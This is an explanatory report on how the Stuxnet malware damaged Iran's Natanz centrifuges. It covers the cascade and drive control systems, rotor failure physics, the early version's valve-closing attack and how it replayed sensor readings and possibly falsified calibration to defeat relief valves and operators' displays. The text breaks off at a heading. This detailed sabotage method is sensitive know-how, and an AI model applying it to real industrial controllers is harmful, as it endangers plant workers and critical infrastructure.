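# How Stuxnet Damaged the Natanz Centrifuges: Rotor Speeds, Cascade Pressures and the Lessons for Learned Controllers

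## What was Stuxnet, and what did it attack at Natanz?

Stuxnet was malicious software that took over industrial controllers at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, and used them to damage the gas centrifuges they ran. Gas centrifuges are metal cylinders that spin at about 63,000 revolutions a minute to separate one kind of uranium from another. An early version of Stuxnet, which existed by November 2007, closed valves so that gas pressure rose inside the centrifuges. A later version, released in June 2009, changed the speed of the cylinders instead. Stuxnet was unknown to the public until June 2010, when VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, found the later version.

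Earlier malicious programs had stolen data or disabled computers. In July 2025 testimony that appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Fully Operational* (2026), Kim Zetter, a journalist who wrote a book on Stuxnet, called it the first known code to physically damage the equipment that computers control. Stuxnet sent valves and motor drives commands that they accept in normal operation, and its designers aimed for breakages of a kind that the plant's operators already expected. Within-envelope sabotage is damage of this sort, done through permitted control actions without obviously violating limits on commands, the machine's physical state or the number of breakdowns that operators consider normal.

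### Enrichment and the centrifuge cascade

Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, the form whose atoms split easily to release energy. Reactor fuel needs between 3 and 5 percent, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Uranium Enrichment*. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Chemical plants first turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride (UF6), so that a machine can sort its molecules by weight. Molecules with uranium-235 are slightly lighter than those with the more common uranium-238. The same method can enrich uranium beyond 5 percent, so a plant that makes reactor fuel can in principle also make weapons-grade uranium, which is about 90 percent uranium-235. This is why other governments wanted Natanz slowed down.

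A gas centrifuge spins UF6 in a tall cylinder, called a rotor, so fast that the heavier molecules concentrate near the wall. The lighter ones stay nearer the middle, and scoops draw off the two streams (NRC). Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so plants pass the enriched stream on to the next centrifuge and send the depleted stream back to the previous one (NRC, *Gas centrifuge*). Engineers call the incoming gas feed, the enriched gas product and the depleted gas tails.

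Centrifuges that share the same feed, product and tails pipes form a stage, and a chain of stages is a cascade. At the time of the attacks, a cascade at Natanz had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages, with fresh gas entering at stage 10. *Stuxnet 0.5*, a 2013 analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues from the security firm Symantec, describes a list of stage sizes found inside the early version of the malware. The sizes rise from two centrifuges at the product end to 24 at the feed stage, then fall to four at the tails end. The cascade depends on a steady, very low gas pressure in each stage. A small rise in pressure cuts the flow of product, and a larger one puts extra load on the rotors.

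### Controllers, converters and screens

A programmable logic controller, or PLC, is an industrial computer that reads sensors and commands valves and motors many times a second. It has no screen or keyboard. Engineers write its program on an ordinary Windows laptop that runs the manufacturer's software, then load it into the controller, often by plugging the laptop in at the cabinet. The PLCs at Natanz came from the German company Siemens.

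The PLC communicates with its instruments and valves through a fieldbus, a small real-time network that usually serves fewer than 255 devices. The PLC controls the speed of a centrifuge motor indirectly, by sending a digital command to a frequency converter, which is a programmable power supply. The motor's speed follows the frequency of the current it receives.

Operators see none of this traffic. They watch supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) screens, which show the plant as a diagram with live pressures, valve positions and alarms. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, the control-system analyst Langner (2013) stresses that the SCADA software displays what it finds in the controller's memory, while the controller alone drives the equipment in real time. Anyone who rewrites the controller's program can therefore change both what the equipment does and what operators see.

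Control engineers also distinguish production systems, which run the process, from protection systems, which are idle until something goes wrong and then act to prevent damage. Stuxnet's early version attacked a protection system at Natanz that, unusually, was hardly ever idle.

### The Cascade Protection System

Iran enriched uranium with the IR-1, a copy of the Pakistani P-1 centrifuge. The P-1 came from a European design of around 1970 that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had stolen. Iran began experimenting with P-1 machines in 1987 and never got them to run reliably. According to Langner's reading of the inspection figures, the IR-1 did at best half the enrichment it should have, probably because Iran ran it at lower gas pressure to reduce stress on the rotors. But Iran could build the machines faster than they broke and keep thousands of spares.

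Iran therefore had to hold pressure steady in a cascade whose centrifuges kept failing, and it used the Cascade Protection System to do this. The system had two layers. In the first, each centrifuge had three fast shut-off valves, one on each of its pipes. When a sensor detected vibration, the valves closed and isolated the centrifuge from its stage. The centrifuge then spun down, and technicians could replace it while the rest of the cascade kept running.

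If several centrifuges in the same stage were isolated before anyone replaced them, gas pressure in that stage climbed. So Iran gave every stage an exhaust valve with its own pressure sensor and controller. When the pressure passed a set value, the valve opened and let gas out until the pressure was normal again. The gas went into the dump system, a set of pipes and vessels that Iran used routinely but other enrichment plants keep for emergencies.

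Langner found no sign that Pakistan needed anything similar, and a photograph of an original cascade at Urenco, the European company behind the design, shows no valves. He guesses that Iranian engineers worked out the exhaust scheme between 2003 and 2006, while enrichment was officially on hold. The system's main controllers were Siemens S7-417s, large PLCs that each served up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges.

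Langner judges that Iran could not have kept enriching uranium without this system, but it had two side effects that were useful to a saboteur. One controller could now shut the valves of nearly a thousand centrifuges and influence whether the relief valves opened. Broken centrifuges had also become a common sight. The monitoring screen showed each machine as a dot, green if running and grey if isolated, and official photographs of President Ahmadinejad's 2008 visit show a cascade running with two grey dots. Langner remarks that no Western plant manager would have released such pictures.

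### The Centrifuge Drive System

The later version of Stuxnet attacked a simpler system, the Centrifuge Drive System, which brought the rotors up to speed and held them there. Each centrifuge had its own motor at the base, and a frequency converter supplied the current. One Siemens S7-315, a much smaller PLC than the S7-417, controlled the 164 drives of a single cascade through six fieldbus segments. The speed needed no adjustment in normal operation, so nobody had much reason to watch it.

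The two systems had separate controllers, and Langner found no coordination in the code between the attacks on them. The systems were linked only through the centrifuges they both acted on. If a change of speed cracked a rotor, the Cascade Protection System would isolate that centrifuge like any other faulty one, and its dot on the monitoring screen would turn grey.

### Versions, dates and spread

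McDonald and colleagues called the earliest recovered version Stuxnet 0.5. The addresses of its command servers, from which it could download updates over the internet, were registered on 3 November 2005. An unidentified person submitted a sample to a public malware-scanning service on 15 November 2007, but no antivirus company recognised it for years. Its makers had programmed it to stop contacting the servers on 11 January 2009 and to stop spreading on 4 July 2009. The compilation dates inside the file don't help to date it, since most are from around 2001.

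A registered address shows preparation but is little evidence of how much of the code existed in 2005. The best account of the years between is journalistic. *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, Zetter's 2026 Zero Day article about another piece of malware from the same period, dates a successful sabotage test in the United States to early 2006, further changes to Stuxnet's code to that May, and Stuxnet's installation in Iran to the autumn of 2007.

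The later versions, known as 1.x, have more reliable dates: 22 June 2009, 1 March 2010 and 14 April 2010. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011), in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, also from Symantec, found that the June 2009 build infected its first computer about twelve hours after its makers compiled it. Version 0.5 was due to stop spreading eleven days after that infection, so the succession looks planned. The 1.x builds still contained disabled parts of the valve attack. Analysts found the later versions first, and Langner initially assumed that the simple attack on rotor speed had come before the elaborate one on the valves. The recovery of version 0.5 showed that the valve attack had come first.

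Natanz had no internet connection, so people had to carry the malware in. Version 0.5 spread only through project files for Step 7, the Siemens software engineers use to write PLC programs, and infected a computer when someone opened such a file on it. The 1.x versions also exploited flaws in Windows to spread through USB sticks and local networks. Each copy recorded the computers it had passed through, and Falliere and colleagues used these records to trace 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. Langner thinks the carriers were contractors who connected the same laptops at Natanz and at their other customers' sites. By late September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, about 60 percent of them in Iran. Nearly all were at sites that had nothing to do with centrifuges, and the code did no physical damage at those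 sites.

### Who made it

On 1 June 2012, David Sanger reported in The New York Times' *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012) that the United States and Israel had developed Stuxnet together. The operation, code-named Olympic Games, began under President George W. Bush, and President Obama sped it up. Sanger had spent 18 months interviewing current and former American, European and Israeli officials, none of whom would let him use their names because the work was still secret, according to a passage that SiliconANGLE (2012) reproduced. The Washington Post also cited officials that week in attributing Stuxnet to the two countries, according to Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012). At that point the US government had never admitted using a cyberweapon.

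Zetter and Modderkolk (2019), in *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran*, later wrote that the CIA and Israel's Mossad asked the Dutch intelligence service for help in 2004. They reported that an Iranian engineer working for the Dutch got into Natanz, sent back data about the plant and later delivered the malware. In January 2024 the newspaper de Volkskrant instead identified the person who released Stuxnet as a Dutchman, Erik van Sabben, according to the summary in DutchNews.nl's *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024). The Dutch service had recruited him in 2005, and he died in a motorbike crash near Dubai two years after the operation. The Dutch government at the time did not know of his role.

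The attribution to the United States and Israel thus rests on anonymous sources. Even so, different newspapers reached the same conclusion, and more than a decade of further reporting has added to it without overturning it. The details are less certain, as the changing account of the engineer shows.

### Four kinds of evidence

Almost everything known about the attacks comes from recovered code, inspection reports, television pictures and journalism, and they are good for different things.

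The code is the best guide to what the designers intended. It specifies the valves to close, the speeds to command and the layout of the target, and anyone with a copy can check a claim about it. But it does not show whether the attack ran or how the centrifuges responded, and Langner notes that nobody outside knows how many controllers at Natanz were infected. It also does not show who wrote it, and the forensic work had reached no conclusion on that when Sanger wrote. McDonald and colleagues believe there were other versions that nobody has recovered.

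Analysts estimate Stuxnet's effects using reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body whose inspectors visited Natanz and reported on its centrifuges and output. These figures can show that machines disappeared and roughly when, but not why. The Institute for Science and International Security (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, inferred that about 1,000 centrifuges had broken from their replacement in late 2009 or early 2010. But IR-1 centrifuges often broke without sabotage, and Langner concedes that the problems in 2009 could in theory have been unrelated to Stuxnet.

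Iranian broadcasters filmed the cascade halls and control rooms, and Langner went through the footage frame by frame, reading pipes, valves and stage boundaries off the operators' screens. This gave outsiders evidence of the plant's layout that is independent of the malware, and the two agree. However, some of the footage shows the smaller pilot plant above ground, some dates from 2012, and none of it shows a Siemens controller. The roles of the two controllers, the S7-417 for the protection system and the S7-315 for the drives, are inferred from the code, though the inference is strong.

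Only the journalism covers the motives, the orders and the people involved, but it is weakest on how the attack worked. Officials told Sanger that a coding error let Stuxnet spread from the centrifuge controls to an engineer's computer, and from there out of Natanz. Langner says this is impossible because an infected controller holds only the attack routine and nothing that could infect a computer. The officials also described centrifuges spinning out of control in 2008, but the only version recovered from that time attacked valves and did not change rotor speed. An unrecovered version may explain this, or the officials may have misremembered two attacks as one.

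## What makes a centrifuge rotor break?

Both of Stuxnet's attacks were designed to break the centrifuge's rotor, a thin metal tube that can fail because of its speed, the gas inside it, or vibration as it speeds up and slows down.

### Wall speed and stress

A point on the rotor's wall travels one circumference per turn, so its speed is v = πdf, where d is the rotor's diameter and f is the number of turns per second, measured in hertz (Hz). Each piece of the wall needs a constant inward pull to keep moving in a circle. The neighbouring metal supplies that pull, which puts the whole wall under tension. In a thin tube, the stress, or tension per unit of area, is σ = ρv², where ρ is the metal's density, so doubling the speed quadruples the stress.

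A rotor breaks when ρv², its density times the square of its wall speed, reaches the metal's strength S. Its maximum speed is therefore √(S/ρ), which depends only on the material. A thicker wall doesn't raise this limit, because the added metal needs as much inward pull as it can provide. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) gives this formula as a first approximation and concludes that rotors need materials that are both strong and light.

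Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, published three key speeds for the IR-1. The highest comes from Stuxnet's code, the lowest from an official close to the IAEA, and the middle one from both the code and an official of a government that tracked Iran's programme. They estimate that the rotor can withstand at most 440 to 450 metres per second. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures and the square law.

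| Frequency | Wall speed | Description | Stress compared with 1,064 Hz | Share of breaking stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,007 Hz | 316 m/s | Speed at which Iran often ran the IR-1 | 0.90 | 49–52% |
| 1,064 Hz | 334 m/s | Nominal speed | 1.00 | 55–58% |
| 1,410 Hz | 443 m/s | Highest speed in Stuxnet's code | 1.76 | 97–101% |

The stress in a rotor grows with the square of its speed, so going from 1,064 to 1,410 Hz, an increase of about a third, raises the stress by about 76 percent. For a rotor that starts at 1,007 Hz, the stress rises by 96 percent. Albright and colleagues expected a rotor that actually reached 1,410 Hz to fly apart.

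The published speeds differ slightly. Langner uses 63,000 revolutions a minute, or 1,050 Hz, the figure A. Q. Khan gave in his 2004 confession. Albright and Stricker (2010), in *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters*, put Iran's usual reduced speed at 1,002 Hz instead of 1,007. These differences change the stress ratios by less than 3 percent. The breaking speed is the more important uncertainty, because 443 metres per second lies within the estimated range and could be just below or just above the true limit. Glaser (2008), in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*, gives a much lower limit of about 350 metres per second for aluminium rotors. That is probably the limit for a machine that has to run for years, while the higher figure is the speed at which the metal fails. Between the two, a rotor may survive for a while. Overloading can also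 start or lengthen a crack, so that the rotor later breaks at a speed it used to withstand.

Running at 1,007 Hz instead of 1,064 cuts the stress on a rotor by about 10 percent. According to the official who tracked the programme, Iran ran its machines slowly so that fewer would break. Wood and colleagues note that a centrifuge's output rises with the fourth power of wall speed in theory and closer to the square in practice. Iran therefore gave up between a tenth and a fifth of each machine's output.

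Albright and colleagues treat this interview as evidence that IR-1s broke often and were sensitive to speed even without malware, because the official spoke in mid-2008, earlier than anyone then thought Stuxnet had reached Iran. But the early version existed by November 2007, though analysts recognised it only years after Albright and colleagues wrote. Its valve attack could have caused some of the breakage the official had heard about. The sensitivity to speed follows from the square law, so it doesn't depend on this interview.

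### Gas pressure at the wall

The spin also presses the gas outwards, much as gravity makes air densest at the ground. When the gas has settled, the pressure at the wall exceeds the pressure at the axis by the factor

p(wall) / p(axis) = exp(Mv²/2RT)

Here M is the mass of one mole of UF6, 0.352 kilograms, R is the universal gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. The exponent compares ½Mv², the kinetic energy of a mole of gas moving with the wall, with RT, a measure of the heat motion that spreads the gas out. UF6 is very heavy and the wall moves very fast, so ½Mv² is much larger than RT.

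At 300 kelvin, slightly above room temperature, and 334 metres per second, the exponent is 7.9 and the wall pressure is about 2,600 times the axis pressure. At 443 metres per second the exponent is 13.8 and the ratio is about a million. It would be easy to conclude that Stuxnet's top speed multiplied the pressure on the wall by 400. It would not have, because the rotor still holds the same gas. Adding up the gas from the axis to the wall gives

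p(wall) = p₀ × A / (1 − e^(−A))

where A is the exponent and p₀ is the pressure that the same gas would have in a stationary rotor at the same temperature. At these speeds e^(−A) is negligible, so the wall pressure is simply A times p₀ and grows as v². It rises from 7.9 to 13.8 times p₀, a factor of 1.76, the same as for the stress in the metal.

The rest of the change in the ratio comes from the axis, where the pressure falls by a factor of more than 200. Glaser describes this as the emptying of the machine's interior. In his version of the relation, the pressure is below a thousandth of its wall value in the inner third of the radius at 334 metres per second and 300 kelvin. At 443 metres per second, this region extends about 70 percent of the way to the wall. These figures are only approximate because they assume a sealed rotor at constant temperature, while a working centrifuge has gas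 flowing through it and warms up when it accelerates.

At constant speed, the wall pressure is proportional to the amount of gas, so doubling the gas raises the pressure more than Stuxnet's top speed would by itself. The early version of Stuxnet exploited this by letting gas into the centrifuges while blocking its way out.

Extra gas adds little direct stress to the rotor. A gram of gas at the wall needs about the same inward pull as a gram of metal, but Wood and colleagues say that a centrifuge holds only a few grams of gas, and the metal tube is far heavier. Even several times the normal amount of gas would therefore stretch the wall only slightly more than the wall's own motion does. Extra gas also increases drag on the stationary scoops, which heats the gas and makes the motor work harder. The most serious danger is that the gas will solidify.

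### When the gas turns solid

At low pressure, UF6 turns from gas to solid without becoming liquid. Langner puts the threshold for solidifying at about 100 millibar at room temperature, a tenth of normal air pressure. The threshold is higher in a warmer rotor. Since the pressure is highest at the wall, the gas there solidifies first, while the pressure nearer the axis is still far below the threshold.

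Wood and colleagues say this effect limits how much UF6 a centrifuge can hold, but they put the maximum pressure at about 0.001 atmosphere, a hundred times lower than Langner's figure. Langner's figure is better because it agrees with the standard vapour pressure of UF6 at room temperature, and because a few grams of gas in a rotor of the IR-1's size would produce a wall pressure of roughly 100 millibar (0.1 atmosphere).

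Gas spreads evenly around the rotor wall, so its load is balanced, but a solid stays where it forms and is unlikely to form evenly. At nominal speed the wall's acceleration is about 230,000 times that of gravity, so a gram of solid on one side pulls outwards with the weight of about 230 kilograms. The direction of that pull turns with the rotor more than a thousand times a second. According to Wood and colleagues, the rotor becomes unbalanced and crashes.

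### Critical speeds

A long tube has natural frequencies at which it bends back and forth, as a guitar string does. No rotor is perfectly balanced, so its slightly off-centre mass pushes it sideways once per turn. When the number of turns per second matches a natural bending frequency, each push strengthens the vibration. Engineers call such a speed a critical speed.

The simplest textbook model treats the rotor as a mass on a flexible shaft, with its centre of mass a small distance e from the centre line. The size of the vibration is then

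e × s² / √((1 − s²)² + (2ζs)²)

where s is the rotor's speed divided by the critical speed, and ζ (zeta) is the damping ratio, which measures how quickly vibration dies away. At the critical speed, s is 1 and the formula reduces to e/(2ζ). With a damping ratio of 1 percent, the rotor bends 50 times as far as its original imbalance. With 5 percent it bends ten times as far. (These ratios are illustrations, not measurements of the IR-1.) At twice the critical speed the factor is only about 1.3, because the rotor now turns almost exactly about its centre of mass. A rotor can therefore run smoothly well above a critical speed that would destroy it if it stayed there.

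Designers accept this risk to get more output. Wood and colleagues write that a centrifuge's output is, in theory, proportional to its length, and that longer tubes have lower bending frequencies. A long, fast machine therefore runs above at least one of these frequencies, which makes it supercritical. Langner classes the IR-1 as supercritical and says a rotor can break whenever it passes through a critical speed.

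Such a rotor passes through each of its critical speeds every time it starts or stops. A centrifuge that runs without interruption for years makes few of these crossings. The later version of Stuxnet commanded centrifuges to slow nearly to a halt and then speed up again. This adds two crossings of each critical speed, even though the rotor never exceeds its normal speed in the process and the stress in its wall falls as it slows.

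Damping and a quick crossing both help protect a rotor at its critical speeds. Wood and colleagues describe flexible joints, called bellows, that absorb some of the vibration and help a rotor accelerate past its resonances. Crossing quickly helps because vibration takes many turns to build up, so it never reaches the full size given by the formula if the rotor leaves the critical speed soon enough. Both protections depend on the rotor being in good condition, because one that is already slightly bent, cracked or out of balance has a larger e and vibrates more on every later crossing.

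### Running down without control

To stop an IR-1 safely, operators slow the rotor, wait for it to stabilise, and slow it again, according to David Albright, founder of the Institute for Science and International Security, in The Intercept's *Israel May Have Destroyed Iranian Centrifuges Simply by Cutting Power* (2021). Without those pauses, he says, the vibration grows until the rotor scrapes its casing, only a few millimetres away, and breaks into shrapnel-like pieces.

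A power cut could do this even though it doesn't stop a rotor suddenly. A rotor without power can only slow down, although BBC's *Centrifuges at Iran's Natanz site likely destroyed, nuclear watchdog says* (2025) describes a power cut sending a centrifuge "spinning out of control". The rotor probably slows gently, because centrifuges have very little friction. Albright and colleagues thought that a 50-minute command to slow down might reduce the speed by less than 200 Hz, or about 4 Hz a minute. At that rate a rotor would take two and a half minutes to pass through a resonance 10 Hz wide, more than enough for the vibration to build up fully.

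When a rotor loses power, the loss of control is more dangerous than the loss of speed. Operators can no longer hold the rotor between two critical speeds until the vibration dies away and then drive it through the next one. Instead, it slows through each critical speed at whatever rate friction allows.

Gas makes an uncontrolled stop worse. Albright and Stricker write that a rotor that runs down with UF6 inside will probably become unbalanced and crash, and that enrichment plants are designed to empty their centrifuges quickly when something goes wrong. They don't explain how the imbalance arises. Resonance is a simpler explanation than solidification. At a critical speed the rotor magnifies any imbalance many times over, so a slightly uneven load that was harmless at full speed could break it. For the gas to solidify, the wall would have to cool or more gas would have to enter from the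 pipes, because the wall pressure in a sealed rotor falls as the speed drops.

One broken rotor can also damage others. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, told The Intercept that metal dust from a crash gets into the cascade's pipes and will probably break more centrifuges. The pipes are so narrow that it's easier to replace them than clean them.

### The power cuts of 2021 and 2025

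Natanz has lost power to sabotage or attack at least twice since Stuxnet. In April 2021 an explosion cut the main supply, and the emergency supply, which Albright said would have kept the centrifuges spinning, also failed. Iranian officials first denied any damage to the plant, then acknowledged that centrifuges had been damaged. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said all the damaged machines were IR-1s. This is only weak evidence that the IR-1 was more fragile than other models, as its reputation suggests, because Natanz had about 6,000 IR-1s and only 1,000 of the newer IR-2m.

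The second and much larger case began on 13 June 2025, when Israel bombed the site. The IAEA (2025) told its board three days later that the attack had destroyed the electrical substation, the main power supply building, the emergency supply and the back-up generators. The agency had seen no sign of a direct hit on the underground hall, but its director general, Rafael Grossi, said that the loss of power might have damaged the centrifuges there. He told the BBC the same day that they had "in great probability" been severely damaged or completely destroyed. Grossi thus thought that a sudden power cut could wreck most of a centrifuge plant even if no bomb reached the machines.

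Within days the evidence became harder to interpret. IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran* (2025), published on 19 June, reported that satellite images showed direct impacts on the underground halls as well. The next day, in *IAEA Director General Grossi's Statement to UNSC on Situation in Iran*, Grossi (2025) told the UN Security Council that ground-penetrating weapons appeared to have struck the main cascade hall on 13 June, the day the power failed. Albright and Faragasso similarly revised their view in *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes*. They first expected damage from the power cut, then found two or three small craters above the halls in an image from 14 June and concluded that the first attack had probably done substantially more. On 22 June the United States dropped at least one much larger bomb on the same halls, which had held more than 18,400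 centrifuges.

Nobody outside Iran has been able to separate these causes by examining the machines. *IAEA confirms entrances to Iran's Natanz enrichment plant were bombed* (Arab News, 2026) reported new strikes on the entrances to the underground plant in March 2026. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that in November Iran had still not let inspectors into any of the sites bombed in June 2025. Grossi's assessment is therefore an expert's expectation of what happens when thousands of rotors run down without control, not a finding from broken ones. The 2021 blackout is better evidence because Iran acknowledged that IR-1s broke, though it never published how many or how they failed.

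## How did the early version raise the pressure?

Stuxnet 0.5 was designed to raise the pressure by cutting two-thirds of a cascade's centrifuges off from the pipes while gas kept flowing in. It did this with the fast shut-off valves that the Cascade Protection System used to isolate vibrating centrifuges. *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2013) explains that these valves exist to contain a crash. A breaking rotor turns its kinetic energy into heat and sends a pulse of hot gas through the pipes, which can break more centrifuges, so the valves have to close within milliseconds. Closing them was an ordinary command at Natanz, and Stuxnet only had to send it to many healthy centrifuges at once.

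### Eight states

McDonald and colleagues reconstructed the attack as a state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and switches to another when certain conditions hold.

| State | What the code does |
|---|---|
| 0. Wait | Checks for about 30 days that the cascades are running steadily |
| 1. Record | Stores 21 seconds of normal sensor readings |
| 2. Close centrifuge valves | Starts replaying the stored readings and isolates most of the centrifuges |
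| 3. Take a low reading | Reopens the product end of one cascade and measures the pressure there |
| 4. Wait for the rise | Lets gas build up for as long as about two hours |
| 5. Change the auxiliary valves | Opens most of the cascade's other valves and waits 2 minutes 53 seconds |
| 6. Hold | Blocks any change to the valves for 6 minutes 58 seconds |
| 7. Reset | Clears its data and returns to state 0 |

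Most of the harm would come in state 4. The code leaves that state if a pressure sensor near the feed reads more than five times its expected value and more than 280 units above it. (McDonald and colleagues don't specify the units.) The second requirement probably guards against false alarms, since in a near vacuum a tiny error can multiply a reading several times.

The code also has time limits. It moves on after 2 hours 3 minutes if no centrifuge valve has changed position since the attack began. If at least four have moved from their recorded positions, the same limit runs from that point. If an auxiliary valve moves, the limit is only 46 minutes. Any one of these conditions is enough, so the attack would finish even if the pressure hardly rose.

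The code does all this to six of the 18 cascades in a module, which holds 2,952 centrifuges in total. The Institute found it unclear why the code attacked only a third of the cascades, but suggested that the designers wanted to do damage without making the operators suspicious. A simpler explanation is the hardware, since one S7-417 controller served at most six cascades.

### Where the gas goes

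The code closes all three valves on each centrifuge that it isolates, so no gas can get in or out. This is the pattern in one cascade:

| Stages | Centrifuges | Isolated | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 (product end) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3–9 | 76 | 57 | 19 |
| 10 (feed) | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| 11–13 | 48 | 37 | 11 |
| 14–15 (tails end) | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Whole cascade | 164 | 110 | 54 |

In the stages that stay partly open, the code picks a random centrifuge to start from and closes the valves of its neighbours in order until it has isolated enough of them. A second attack would therefore usually strain a different set of machines, and the failures would look more like the scattered ones the operators were used to.

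Fresh UF6 enters at stage 10, where all 24 centrifuges keep separating it. The enriched gas moves towards stage 1 and the depleted gas towards stage 15, as usual. But only six of the 20 centrifuges in stage 9 can take in gas, and only three of the 16 in stage 8. Stages 3 to 7 have two open centrifuges each. Gas that gets through stage 3 reaches the feed pipe of stage 2 and stops there, because the normal route to the product outlet runs through that stage's two centrifuges and both are isolated. On the tails side, the gas stops at stage 14 in the same way.

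In normal operation, as much gas leaves a cascade as enters it. If nothing can leave, the amount inside grows steadily, and at constant temperature the pressure grows with it:

p / p₀ = 1 + t/τ

Here p₀ is the normal pressure, t is the time since the outlets closed, and τ is the time the feed takes to deliver as much gas as the open part of the cascade normally holds. The pressure reaches five times normal when t = 4τ. Since the code waits for about two hours at most, the gas could reach that level only if τ was about half an hour or less. Isolating 110 centrifuges shortens τ, because the same feed then has only a third of the rotors to fill. The formula overestimates how fast the pressure rises, because the feed would slow down as the pressure in the cascade increased.

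The pressure would also rise unevenly. Just after the valves close, gas that normally spreads over 20 centrifuges in stage 9 has to go through six, and gas that normally spreads over 16 centrifuges in stage 8 has to go through three. The Institute therefore expected the 30 open centrifuges outside the feed stage, about 18 percent of the cascade, to fail first. If the feed stage failed as well, the attack would destroy all 54 open centrifuges, a third of the cascade.

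The Institute also considered the case where the pipes at the two ends of the cascade stayed open. The 54 centrifuges would settle into a smaller cascade of 11 stages, which would produce less uranium at a lower enrichment. The only danger would come at the start, when the flow into the open centrifuges outside the feed stage might jump to four or five times its normal rate. The gas would need a way round the isolated end stages. The Institute lists five valves for drawing off product and tails at different enrichment levels, which might provide one. The case with closed ends is more likely, because Stuxnet's designers would have had little reason to isolate every centrifuge in the last two stages at each end, or to wait two hours for the pressure to rise, if the gas could flow out.

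The isolated centrifuges were also at risk. They keep spinning with a little gas trapped inside, which heats up as it strikes the scoops and cannot carry the heat away. Operators normally reopen the valves within a few minutes. The Institute suggested that after two hours the gas might have begun to break down, and its by-products might have blocked the scoops' narrow openings. It called this case poorly understood because it doesn't arise in normal operation.

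Stuxnet also disabled the first layer of the protection system during the attack. Langner found that the plant's own program kept running but its commands no longer reached the valves. If one of the open centrifuges began to vibrate, the program could not isolate it, and the hot gas from a crash could spread to its neighbours.

### Getting round the relief valves

The second layer of the protection system, the exhaust valve on each stage, should have stopped the attack. As long as those valves worked, closing the outlets would only have sent the gas into the dump system.

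False readings inside the S7-417 could not keep these valves shut, because each valve had its own pressure controller, which opened it without the S7-417. *Stuxnet und die Folgen* (2017), the revised German edition of Langner's report, explains that the S7-417 could also operate the valves directly, for example when technicians cleaned the plant. But each pressure controller had a display in the cascade hall, and anyone in front of it would have seen the pressure climb.

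Langner thinks the designers used false calibration to deal with both the valves and the displays. A sensor turns pressure into an electrical signal, but never perfectly, so the pressure controller stores corrections that convert each signal into the true pressure. If Stuxnet replaced these corrections with false ones, the controller could convert every signal into the normal pressure. It would then not open the valve, and its display would show nothing unusual.

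Six more sensors, at the points where gas enters and leaves the cascade, needed the same treatment. Without it, the blocked flow would have made the feed sensors read high and the product and tails sensors read low. The plant would then have raised an alarm and closed its main feed valves, cutting off the gas the attack needed. According to Langner, Iran used the same equipment and logic at these points as on the exhaust valves, so one method would have worked on all 21 sensors.

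False calibration is an inference, though Langner has not always presented it as one. When Langner (2013) announced his analysis, he listed the manipulation of the pressure controllers among its surprises without caveat. In the full report, he writes that he assumes it "with some uncertainty left". He also had to infer the connection between the S7-417 and the pressure controllers, because the pressure controller model he identified in Iranian footage has no built-in link to the fieldbus. McDonald and colleagues describe no calibration step in any of the eight states.

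The best argument for Langner's idea is that the pressure could never have come near five times normal unless something held the exhaust valves shut. His idea might also explain why the code takes a low pressure reading in state 3. McDonald and colleagues write only that the code replays this reading later, which doesn't explain why it needs a low reading when it already has a normal one. A programmer could use both readings to work out how a sensor's signal relates to pressure. But this is a guess, and the code can run without the low reading. If it has failed to get a proper normal reading in state 2, it skips state 3 and uses built-in values.

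### What the auxiliary valves did

McDonald and colleagues describe up to 25 "auxiliary valves" in each cascade, which they think control the flow into and out of single stages or the whole cascade. In state 5, the code opens all of these except numbers 17, 18 and 20. The researchers' account of the attack does not involve relief valves.

Langner replied that Symantec's results mostly matched his own, but that the first fifteen of these valves relieve excess pressure. His evidence is a control-room screen from 2010, which shows a row of valves with arrows pointing out of the stages into a collecting pipe separate from the feed, product and tails pipes. The valves' labels begin with EP, one of the prefixes that McDonald and colleagues found listed in the code for auxiliary valves. The Institute likewise thought that most of the 25 could be valves on the dump line, one for each of the 15 stages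 and two more at its ends. Langner is therefore probably right that the first fifteen valves relieved excess pressure.

Langner also writes that the relief valves stay closed during the attack, but the code contradicts this. In state 5 it opens all but three of the auxiliary valves, and McDonald and colleagues think it probably opens one earlier, in state 3, at stage 1 of a single cascade. Most likely, with that one possible exception, the relief valves stay shut for up to two hours, then open and let the gas out into the dump system before the code returns control to the plant. The Institute reads the end of the attack in the same way. The three valves that the code leaves alone are consistent with this sequence, because valves 18 to 20 in Langner's numbering are on the feed line, so at least two of the three have nothing to do with relieving pressure.

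We can't fully answer this question from the code, because it only writes values to numbered outputs and doesn't show what Iran had wired to them. The code's 46-minute limit suggests that the designers were prepared for a relief valve to open too early.

Gas in the dump system is weaker evidence. In the German edition, Langner notes that IAEA inspectors found more UF6 there than usual during that period, as he would expect after such an attack. The gas could not have got there if the valves had never opened. But the protection system might have released the gas once it received true readings again, and the plant had other reasons to empty centrifuges when so many were failing.

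### How high was the pressure meant to go?

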